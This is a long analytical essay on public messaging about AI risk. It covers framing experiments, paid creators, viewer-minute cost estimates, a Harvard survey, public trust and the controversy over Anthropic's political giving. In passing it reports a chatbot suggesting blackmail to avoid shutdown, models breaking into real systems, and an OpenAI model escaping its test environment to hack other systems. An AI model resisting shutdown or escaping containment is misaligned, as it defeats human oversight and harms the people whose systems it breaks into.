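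Participants saw either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject more than in tone. In the first experiment, participants then judged what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they judged how likely various outcomes were and how serious their impact would be. In the third, they judged all three.

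Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes. In the first experiment, the headlines also made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of existential risk distracted people from immediate harms.

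One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment found a small difference in the other direction, which could easily have been due to chance. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". For individual readers, that conclusion is a little too strong but probably close to right.

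The critics were also worried about funders, journalists and legislators, who have limited attention. A survey respondent can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, saying that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Britain's decision to leave bias out of its AI Security Institute's work, for example, could be a case of other dangers crowding out bias, or it could be a sensible division of labour.

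*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers each step of the institutional version of the argument. For the argument to hold, talk of extinction must increase hype and investment, and that increase must distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first step, that ChatGPT drew investment into AI and faster development then made people worry about extinction. It takes more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. A study of grants, hearings and news coverage over several years could test these claims better than another survey.

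### The effect of the word "safety"

No published experiment appears to have tested the phrase "AI safety" against "AI security" or "AI guardrails" with everything else held the same, so advice about the label is mostly guesswork. Safe to Say, a messaging service for campaigners, tells clients to avoid "AI safety" because it is becoming partisan. It tests its recommendations on simulated audiences, which may only reproduce what people already assume about voters. It also cites a study of 60,000 people in which replacing "ban" with "standards" moved support by 9 to 20 points. But a ban and a standard are different policies, so people could have been responding to the policy rather than the wording.

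"Safety" does not seem to put people off when it describes a goal. In Gallup's October 2025 poll, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people in all seven countries preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. However, neither survey compared "safety" with another word, and Gallup's question also mentioned data security, which may have added to the support.

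*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing wording alone, but it studies a different kind of language, descriptions that make AI sound human. The researchers wrote two versions of neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. One version said, for instance, that nobody understands how models "think", and the other that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Between January and May 2026, they collected 815 usable responses from Americans, who answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered loss of control, jobs, safety testing, responsibility for harm and AI's overall effect on society.

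The human-sounding language made little or no difference. But views changed substantially among the 97 participants who instead read articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Longer exposure to a warning can also change people's views outside a survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports this effect in an audience at Harvard. The content of a text about AI therefore seems to matter much more than how human the text makes AI sound. A political label could still have more effect than a word like "thinks", which has no association with a party. "AI safety", for example, might remind a Republican of Anthropic's quarrel with the White House.

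An experiment could separate the word from the theme by varying both at once. Suppose a pollster asks four random groups whether they support tests of new AI models, and gets these invented results:

| Reason given for the tests | "AI safety tests" | "AI security tests" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may harm children | 76% | 75% |
| People may lose control of AI | 64% | 68% |

Replacing "safety" with "security" adds four points when the subject is loss of control and makes almost no difference when it is children. The theme matters more. Messages about children score 12 points higher than messages about loss of control under "safety" and 7 points higher under "security". A campaign that switched from safety tests against loss of control to security tests for children would gain 11 points. The change of theme accounts for the whole gain, though campaigners might credit the new word.

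The pollster should also test the word as a label for a group, because "an AI safety organisation supports this bill" could put off people who have no objection to safety tests. Each version of the question would need about 2,200 people to have a good chance of detecting a four-point difference, so the four versions in the table would need about 8,800. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants. At that price, recruitment for the label test would cost roughly $72,000, which is very little for groups that spent tens of millions on the 2026 elections.

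## How videos, news and public events carry warnings about AI

Everyone in a message test reads the whole warning, but elsewhere people come across AI risk in a news story, podcast, video or film trailer whose makers have decided what to keep. A warning can make people aware of a risk they had never heard of, change what they believe about it, or teach them that worrying about AI is something one political side does. Campaigners mostly have view counts, which are evidence only of awareness.

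### News reports

The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI suited news reporting because it was one sentence long and famous people had signed it. But it gave no probability and didn't explain how extinction might happen, so a reporter who relied on it could say that experts were worried but not how worried they were.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent. "Experts fear extinction" and "Most experts think extinction unlikely" would both be defensible headlines for that result, but someone who saw only one would be badly informed. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer told readers that most experts see no scientific support for claims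 of imminent danger to humanity. That is also compatible with the survey, since a 5 per cent chance at an unspecified date isn't an imminent danger.

Extinction was also only one of many AI subjects in the press. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find themes in 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. The newspaper themes included computer chips, self-driving cars, surgery, misinformation, the Hollywood strike and campaigns about doomsday or autonomous weapons. One Twitter theme grouped "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out". Newspapers wrote relatively more about the parts of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, while Twitter users wrote more about issues such as European law. The articles predate the 2026 incidents in which models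 broke into real systems, so coverage has probably changed since.

The researchers also conducted 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found three recurring arguments: whether people should build AI from explicit rules or let it learn from data, whether it is a tool or more like a coworker, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. On the last question, interviewees tended to stress only the benefits or only the risks. One said he would "switch off completely" at words like "catastrophic". The interviewees were AI professionals found through LinkedIn events, so the public may argue about different things.

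Anthis and colleagues think that warnings can backfire when people simplify them. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may become "Superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their best example is Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. They consider this mechanism plausible but did not measure how often it happens. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that headlines about existential risk can change beliefs, but participants read the headlines as part of the study rather than coming across them on their own.

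### Podcasts, books and film

Long podcasts have the most room for detail. A guest can spend two hours explaining how people might lose control of an AI system, and the host can push back. But Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and short videos about AI safety, says people watch on average 12 per cent of his most popular podcast episodes, and about 40 per cent of a good 12-minute video. At those rates, the average viewer would watch about 14 minutes of a two-hour interview and 5 minutes of the video, but might leave the interview before the guest reaches the evidence.

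Trazzi gave these figures in a comment on *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), which compared what AI safety channels cost with how long people watch them. YouTube figures also leave out people who only listen. The host of the podcast *Cognitive Revolution* told Abramovitch that he got more engagement from audio than from video.

A podcast with a modest audience can matter if influential people listen. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer whose declared fans include heads of state and heads of very large companies. Abramovitch left him out because few of his episodes were about AI safety. Nobody had mentioned Patel when Abramovitch informally asked people to name AI safety YouTubers.

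Books take even longer, around 1,000 minutes by Abramovitch's rough estimate. He plans to give reading more weight than watching because it takes more effort. Many people probably learn about a book like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* through an interview or a talk rather than by reading it. Others will know only the title, which states the book's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it.

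The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, had 5.8 million YouTube views by April 2026. Those views don't show how many people watched the film or agreed with it. Documentary makers also have to compete with fiction. Anthis and colleagues think that decades of films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* have led people to picture AI as a humanlike machine, and that this picture will be hard to change. The Future of Life Institute is trying to influence that kind of storytelling too. Its *AI Narrative Project* (2026) page recommends a $250,000 grant to engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

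### Creators whom safety groups pay

Safety donors mainly courted elite institutions for a decade, but several groups now pay online creators to reach audiences the groups lack. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on the popular science channel SciShow got 1.8 million.

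The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by April 2026 through a programme it launched the year before, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* page says it wants creators who already have a following, preferably ones who will cover AI safety regularly. In September 2026 the institute gave priority to three subjects: the industry's "race-to-replace" people, harms and incidents from advanced AI, and loss of control. The first is close to what the AI populists talk about, so the programme covers more than the safety field's original worry.

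Other groups train creators. The Frame Fellowship brought together about a dozen for eight weeks, including former climate campaigners and someone who had made videos about books, and required 60 per cent of their output to cover AI's effects on society. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, they produced more than 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, or roughly 27,000 each. Afterwards, 60 per cent of the fellows received funding or contracts from groups including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly talks about AI through work and jobs. Her TikTok audience is about 70 per cent women, with many viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora, and might not otherwise hear from the safety field.

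A creator who accepts sponsorship doesn't necessarily share the sponsor's fears. Hank Green, who made the paid episode for SciShow, said he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes the opposing view seriously. He has also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype. His viewers may therefore get a more balanced picture than ControlAI would give them, but also a weaker warning.

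Online video can also distort a warning, because creators can gain viewers by emphasizing its most frightening detail. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did poorly until he found a detail deep in the research paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then reached 10 million views, probably in large part because of the new title, since the video itself stayed the same. But the title led viewers to expect an experiment about murder, and people who saw only the title learned nothing about the artificial conditions of the laboratory test.

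Payment by audience size would strengthen that temptation. A proposal on Manifund, a website for funding such projects, offered creators $100 for an AI safety video with at least 5,000 views in its first week, $200 for 50,000 and $400 for 100,000. A careful video with 4,000 views would earn nothing. The aim was to replace one perspective that reaches a million people with a hundred that reach 100,000 each.

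### Creators on the industry's side

Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, runs the industry's best-known campaign. Its marketing agencies offered influencers money for videos about China. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (October 2025) reported that the group was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rules instead of state ones.

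A less visible campaign ran among conservative influencers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) found that over 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share a series of mostly pro-industry articles. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, noticed that their links all passed through the same tracking address, which he connected to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. More than 8,000 posts used that address. Most were unrelated to AI, but at least two dozen campaigns were about it.

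The most common messages called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke" or defended the Trump administration's policy on selling chips to China. Others attacked "AI doomers". Only three of the articles took a cautious or pro-safety view. Some of the articles may have been advertisements, since the website Trending Politics had filed four of its five articles as sponsored.

The tracking links are good evidence that the campaigns shared a middleman, but weaker evidence of who paid. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to David Sacks. Urban Legend works for many clients with conflicting aims, and it declined to comment.

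AI companies also pay creators to promote their products. *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026) reports fees of $400,000 to $600,000 per creator for campaigns lasting several months. One such contract would fund four to six months of the Future of Life Institute's planned programme. The videos show people how to use AI at work and don't discuss regulation, but they may still affect how dangerous AI seems. There is also little evidence of their effect. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that influencers gave it better value than traditional media, but provided no figures.

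### What each side discloses

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), no U.S. federal rule requires influencers to disclose payment for political support. The Federal Trade Commission requires labels on paid commercial posts but exempts political ones. Four states have disclosure rules, but these cover only state and local races. TikTok bans paid political posts, which can discourage disclosure because a creator who labels a post risks losing it. In California's 2026 primary for governor, seven disclosures of payments from one campaign appeared in a hidden section for potentially offensive comments.

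Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) warn in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* that viewers may mistake what this industry produces for authentic grassroots content. A bill from Representative Mark Takano would require a label whenever a candidate or political committee pays. If the requirement is limited to those payers, it would cover Leading the Future but probably not nonprofits such as Build American AI or the Future of Life Institute.

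Safety groups' written policies promise viewers more disclosure. The Future of Life Institute requires every creator it funds to disclose its support in a way that suits the platform, while most of the posts Model Republic traced had no label. But this compares one side's written policy with the other side's actual posts. A similar search through posts by safety-funded creators might also find missing labels. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies.

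Viewers who know which group paid for a message may still not know who funded the group. Citation Needed notes that Build American AI does not have to name its donors, although campaign filings showed that it had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* criticises Build American AI for calling a mailing list "grassroots" when it had built the list mostly through paid advertisements. It also notes that Public First Action, on the safety side, describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech" although Anthropic, its known donor, was then worth $380 billion.

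### What a minute of attention costs

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to give donors a way to compare AI safety channels. They started with the time people spend watching:

viewer-minutes = views × video length × share of the video watched

For Robert Miles, one of the earliest AI safety YouTubers, Abramovitch collected the views and lengths of all the videos and assumed that people watched a third of each one. That came to 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles had received about $300,000 over three years from a grant fund, so Abramovitch assumed a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years:

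31.6 million viewer-minutes ÷ $1 million = 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar

He then multiplied the result by three weights, for how valuable the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what the donor wants people to hear. Miles's videos score 1 for conveying their message, because they are the standard for that weight. His audience scores 12, compared with 1 for a person chosen at random from the world, partly because three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles. If his message also scores 1, a dollar buys about 379 "quality-adjusted" minutes.

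| What a dollar buys | Minutes | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles's channel, audience weight 12 | 31.6 | 379 |
| The same channel, audience weight 4 | 31.6 | 126 |
| Paying people the average world wage to watch | 10 | – |
| Paying YouTube to promote a video | 8 | – |
| A Super Bowl advertisement, audience weight 3 | 8 | 24 |

On the unweighted figures, Miles's channel was about four times as cost-effective as advertising, which is impressive if the estimates of his costs and watch time are roughly right. The weighted figure depends mostly on a judgement about his viewers. Giving his audience a weight of 4, as Abramovitch did for the channel Rational Animations, would cut that figure by two-thirds.

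The creators disputed the numbers too. The study gave Trazzi's TikTok account 18 weighted minutes per dollar, but he calculated 389. He said the study had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten and counted $24,000 in costs when he had spent $8,000. Abramovitch stood by the costs because he had included everyone's unpaid time. Another reader, Michael Dickens, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, while Miles had 7.

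Despite these disagreements, the measure quickly became a selling point. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* described a paid programme for twenty creators as "attention arbitrage", on the grounds that each dollar would yield about 120 viewer-minutes.

More total viewing time does not always mean more persuasion. Jeff Kaufman, commenting on the study, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. The long video would still score higher, with 240 million viewer-minutes to the short one's 200 million. Abramovitch replied that he might prefer the short video too, but would choose the long one if it reached 5 or 6 million people.

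Neither option shows what viewers thought. A fan who already fears extinction, a newcomer who changes their mind and a sceptic who finds the argument ridiculous all add the same number of minutes if they watch to the end. Trazzi's most popular TikTok video had 1.4 million views and brought him about 11,000 followers, less than 1 per cent of views. Following an account is a sign of interest, but those followers may already have agreed with him. Detecting a change in belief requires questioning viewers before and after they watch, and including a comparison group.

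### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares spoke at a public event on 11 March 2026. Soares talked about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. An hour with about 180 people is worth some 11,000 viewer-minutes by Abramovitch and Chen's measure, and Miles's channel delivers that many for around $350. However, Kestin and Soares also asked people what they believed.

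Before and after the event, people used their phones to estimate the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the next one up.

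Newcomers changed their minds most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject. Only two experts changed their answers, too few to conclude that expertise makes people resist the argument.

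The audience was unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and 93 per cent of them agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70 per cent agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they found Soares unconvincing, the results overstate his effect.

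Soares also had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote the book and the study. The paper acknowledges most of the other weaknesses, including that people may feel pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up survey weeks later, when the effect may have faded, as it did in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues.

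Still, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. An hour of argument can probably persuade interested newcomers, at least briefly. A stronger study would offer places at random to people who had signed up, then survey all of them three months later, including those not offered a place.

### Whether a channel gives the warning a political side

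People can come to believe in AI risk without connecting it to a party. Whether they make that connection may depend on who else uses the channel where they heard about it. A conservative who follows the influencers in the Urban Legend campaigns could see Anthropic called "woke" many times before hearing what its safety tests are for. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher who features prominently in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, also appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders. That video probably introduced many people to the risk, but some of them may also have concluded that it was one of Sanders's causes.

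The Future of Life Institute tries to prevent this by showing support from all sides. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, points to a declaration on AI whose supporters include Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left and Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right. Science channels and videos about work may avoid the problem more easily, because their viewers aren't watching for politics. But a creator known for climate campaigning could lead viewers to associate warnings about AI with climate politics.

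Anthis and colleagues did not sort newspapers by their politics, so the themes they found don't show how far coverage differs by party. Their collection ranged from *The Wall Street Journal* to *China Daily* and *The Times of India*. A researcher could test the effect of the presenter directly by having a conservative podcaster, a progressive podcaster and a science presenter give the same two-minute explanation, and showing each version to a different random group. Viewers would then say how likely they think loss of control over AI is and which party they think worries about it more. If the groups gave similar answers about the risk but different answers about the parties, the presenter would have changed only which party viewers associate with the concern. The Harvard survey could have provided a little of this evidence if it had recorded respondents' politics as well as their jobs.

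## Whom the public trusts on AI risk, and what political money does to that trust

Most people can't test an AI model for dangerous behaviour, so when they hear a warning they have to judge the person giving it. Trust here covers several judgements. People who trust an AI system expect it to work properly, and people who trust an AI company expect it to build such systems responsibly. Trusting the government on AI mostly means thinking it is competent to regulate. Scientists and campaigners can't pass laws, so trusting them means believing that they know their subject and aren't hiding a motive.

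The same person can give very different answers to different questions about trust in AI. A nurse might find that a chatbot summarises her notes well, but still suspect that its maker would keep quiet about a dangerous flaw and doubt that any regulator would find it.

### Low confidence in nearly everyone

Americans trust AI more to produce content than to make decisions. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Forty-nine per cent agreed at least somewhat that generative AI can produce reliable content, but only 22 per cent thought it could make the right decisions without human supervision.

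Confidence in the institutions that regulate, develop and use AI is also low. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Sixty-seven per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
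|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

There is less evidence about trust in scientists. Eom and colleagues write that the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but their summary doesn't give the size of the gap. They also scored people on an index combining trust in science, deference to scientists and belief in the benefits of science. Seventy-five per cent of the highest scorers supported AI research, against 50 per cent of the lowest, yet the two groups were about equally likely to see AI as a serious risk to society (48 and 53 per cent). Respect for science seems to go with support for AI research more than with worry about AI, which is a problem for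 campaigners who hope eminent scientists will convince the public of the risks.

None of these figures covers campaigners, and many people probably have no opinion of them. Akshyae Singh, who trains creators to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that the usual public response to the field is "Who are you guys?"

### What a change of president did

In 2024, under Joe Biden, Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, this had reversed. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence had risen by 20 points, while the share of Republicans had fallen by nine. These changes largely offset each other, so the national share rose by only five points.

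Worry about AI did not split by party in the same way. In the Wisconsin survey, nine months into Trump's term, 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans chose one of the two highest ratings for AI's risk to society. Confidence in regulation probably differs from worry about AI because people who rate the government's competence are also judging whoever is running it, so a Democrat could lose confidence in federal regulation in January 2025 without learning anything new about AI.

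The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* offers another explanation, that the public had noticed Washington's failure to produce coherent rules. That may account for some of the Democratic loss of confidence, but Republicans saw the same failure and became more confident. The timing also suggests that the change of president played a part. The Next Web cites a March 2025 Pew survey, taken two months after Trump took office, in which 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. The wording differed from the later survey's, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but Republicans had already overtaken Democrats in trust.

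Confidence in companies changed less overall, though the change matters more for the politics of AI. The national figure was 59 per cent in both years, but the gap between the parties grew from one point to 12. The parties' opinions of the risk stayed close together, while their opinions of the industry diverged. That divergence may be because several technology executives allied themselves with Trump in the meantime, although Pew's figures can't confirm it.

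People can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still want it to set rules. Most Democrats think the government has done too little to regulate AI, although they are now more doubtful than members of any other party that it would do so well.

### How trust relates to support for rules

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023 to examine how different kinds of trust relate to support for restrictions. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was highest for large language models, at 4.0, compared with 3.4 for companies and 3.1 for governments.

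The researchers' conclusion that people who trust the government favour regulation is true only in a particular sense. Taken alone, trust in governments went with *less* support for slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28). People who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems, and those who trusted companies and systems wanted fewer restrictions. A broader index, which included belief in governments' power to regulate, had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown.

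The relationship became positive when the researchers compared people with similar trust in companies and AI. Among them, a rise of one standard deviation on the index of trust in government went with a rise of 0.23 standard deviations in support for slowing AI down. The same rise in trust in companies went with a fall of 0.27 in that support, and the same rise in trust in AI systems went with a fall of 0.37. Someone who distrusts everyone, like the nurse, therefore has a reason to support a slowdown and a reason not to, because she wants someone to restrain the companies but doubts that the government can.

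Perceived risk mattered more than any kind of trust. When Bullock and colleagues added it to their analysis, the figure for trust in government fell to 0.16. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.49 in support for a slowdown and 0.59 in support for bans on the most advanced AI. People who think AI is dangerous seem to want rules whatever they think of the institutions. A campaign group's poor reputation may still matter, though, because people form their view of the danger partly by listening to sources they trust. If reputation affects whether listeners believe a group's warnings, the figure for risk already includes some of the effect of trust, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two.

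### Money from a company that the rules would cover

Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action created the most obvious credibility problem in the 2026 campaign, because a company that builds powerful AI was paying for a campaign about how to regulate such companies.

When Anthropic announced its first $20 million donation in February, it argued that opponents of safeguards had vast resources and that few organised groups were working on the other side. It denied that the policies were self-serving, saying that good governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also wanted transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which partly answers the charge that such rules crush start-ups. By July, when it gave another $20 million, Anthropic thought transparency was not enough and wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims,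 impose penalties, and slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

Even if these reasons are sincere, the money could still damage the group that receives it. Axios reported that Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, so Anthropic's share was then at most a quarter. The July gift could have raised that share to as much as two-fifths. Public First Action may never have taken instructions from Anthropic, but voters who hear about the money can't check.

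Anthropic's assurance that neither gift could influence an election is also harder to explain now that the company has a committee for giving to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes AnthroPAC, which the company registered in April to support members of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, giving up to $5,000 a year each. Many large corporations have similar committees, which the law treats quite differently from gifts to nonprofits, but few voters will know the difference.

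David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Critics who want strict rules object more specifically to a draft federal bill that the company circulated privately to lawmakers and that leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described the draft as a variation on the proposed Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Public First Action, which Anthropic was funding, opposes overriding state law unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Whether the draft met that condition depends on how one weighs its new federal duties against the state laws they would have replaced, but the secrecy made people less likely to judge it generously.

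Mowshowitz doesn't habitually oppose Anthropic, and credits it with bold stands that hurt its own interests. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which also campaigns for regulation, asked publicly why anyone should trust the company. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), a summary of another outlet's article, reports that Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises the standard for its competitors. That reply explains why Anthropic builds advanced models, but not why it drafted the bill in private.

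The dispute became much more public on 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, which had persuaded company heads to sign its warning about extinction in 2023, organised a signed statement against Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation".

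*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's case. Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage. In February, it dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development and made its first gift to Public First Action. The center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories include much of the safety movement's public leadership: Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, Nate Soares, and the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Some signatories run AI companies, so Anthropic isn't the only party to this argument with a commercial interest.

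That list makes it hard to believe that AI safety is simply Anthropic's cause. But someone who reads only the headline may conclude that companies use "safety" to sell their products, and judge the campaigners the same way.

The statement is good evidence that prominent specialists distrust the company, but not that the public's trust has changed. Pew's survey can't show whether it has, because it began five days after Anthropic announced its first gift. Only 6 per cent of the adults surveyed had ever used Claude, so most Americans may have no strong opinion of Anthropic to lose. When the Axios Harris poll first included the company in the spring, its reputation was almost the same in both parties, but that was before the leaked bill and the November statement. It is therefore plausible that Anthropic's money damages the safety label, but nobody has measured this.

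In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "political backlash" over its stance on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the same sentence, it also warned of heightened scrutiny and disproportionate regulatory action, which suggests that the company was thinking at least as much about officials as about voters.

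### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

Some sceptics believe that warnings about superintelligent AI also advertise it, because a company that says it fears its product might overpower humanity is also telling customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily capable.

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) writes that the camp worried about AI risk is well-meaning and "not full of cynics and frauds", but he objects to the effect of its language. If experts keep saying that today's systems are six to ten years from surpassing human intellect, he argues, people will assume that the systems are already good enough for jobs they can't do. A hospital, for example, might buy an unreliable diagnostic tool because everyone says such tools will soon outperform doctors.

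He also thinks that this language moves responsibility away from companies. When engineers call a faulty output deception by a scheming machine, they leave out the company's own choices about design and sales. He compares AI with the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose dangerous design led manufacturers to change how they built cars. Nobody attributed the danger to the car's intentions. In his view, everyone in AI policy can now accept the word "safety" because it avoids an argument about corporate power.

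Others find the companies' own conduct suspicious. Newsroom America reports that *MIT Technology Review* called Anthropic's messaging a master class in "narrative capture", citing, among other examples, a speech in which Jack Clark told economists and bankers that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun. People inside the safety field understand this suspicion. In a survey of safety experts that Transformer describes, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, compared the leading laboratories to oil companies whose founders had all been deeply concerned about climate change. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, said in the same survey that an outsider would find it hard to trust the field's stated motives when they so often led to the same results as seeking power.

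People who warn about AI are sometimes accused of selling something, and there are several replies to this charge, some better than others. One is that the warnings are older than the products. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about AI before the leading laboratories existed, and Soares, his co-author, has just signed a statement against one of those laboratories. This is a good defense of campaigners, but it doesn't defend company executives.

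Another reply is that Anthropic repeats its warnings where they might frighten investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and about 100 of this document's 335 pages concern risks, so a sceptic can fairly treat the warning as legal caution.

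Part of Salvaggio's case is now out of date. He wrote in October 2025 that the evidence for a path to superintelligence was flimsy and that the machines seemed to him "hopelessly stupid". In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Warnings about such models therefore describe real capabilities. His concern about misplaced trust is still valid, since a model that can break into a network may also give a patient bad advice.

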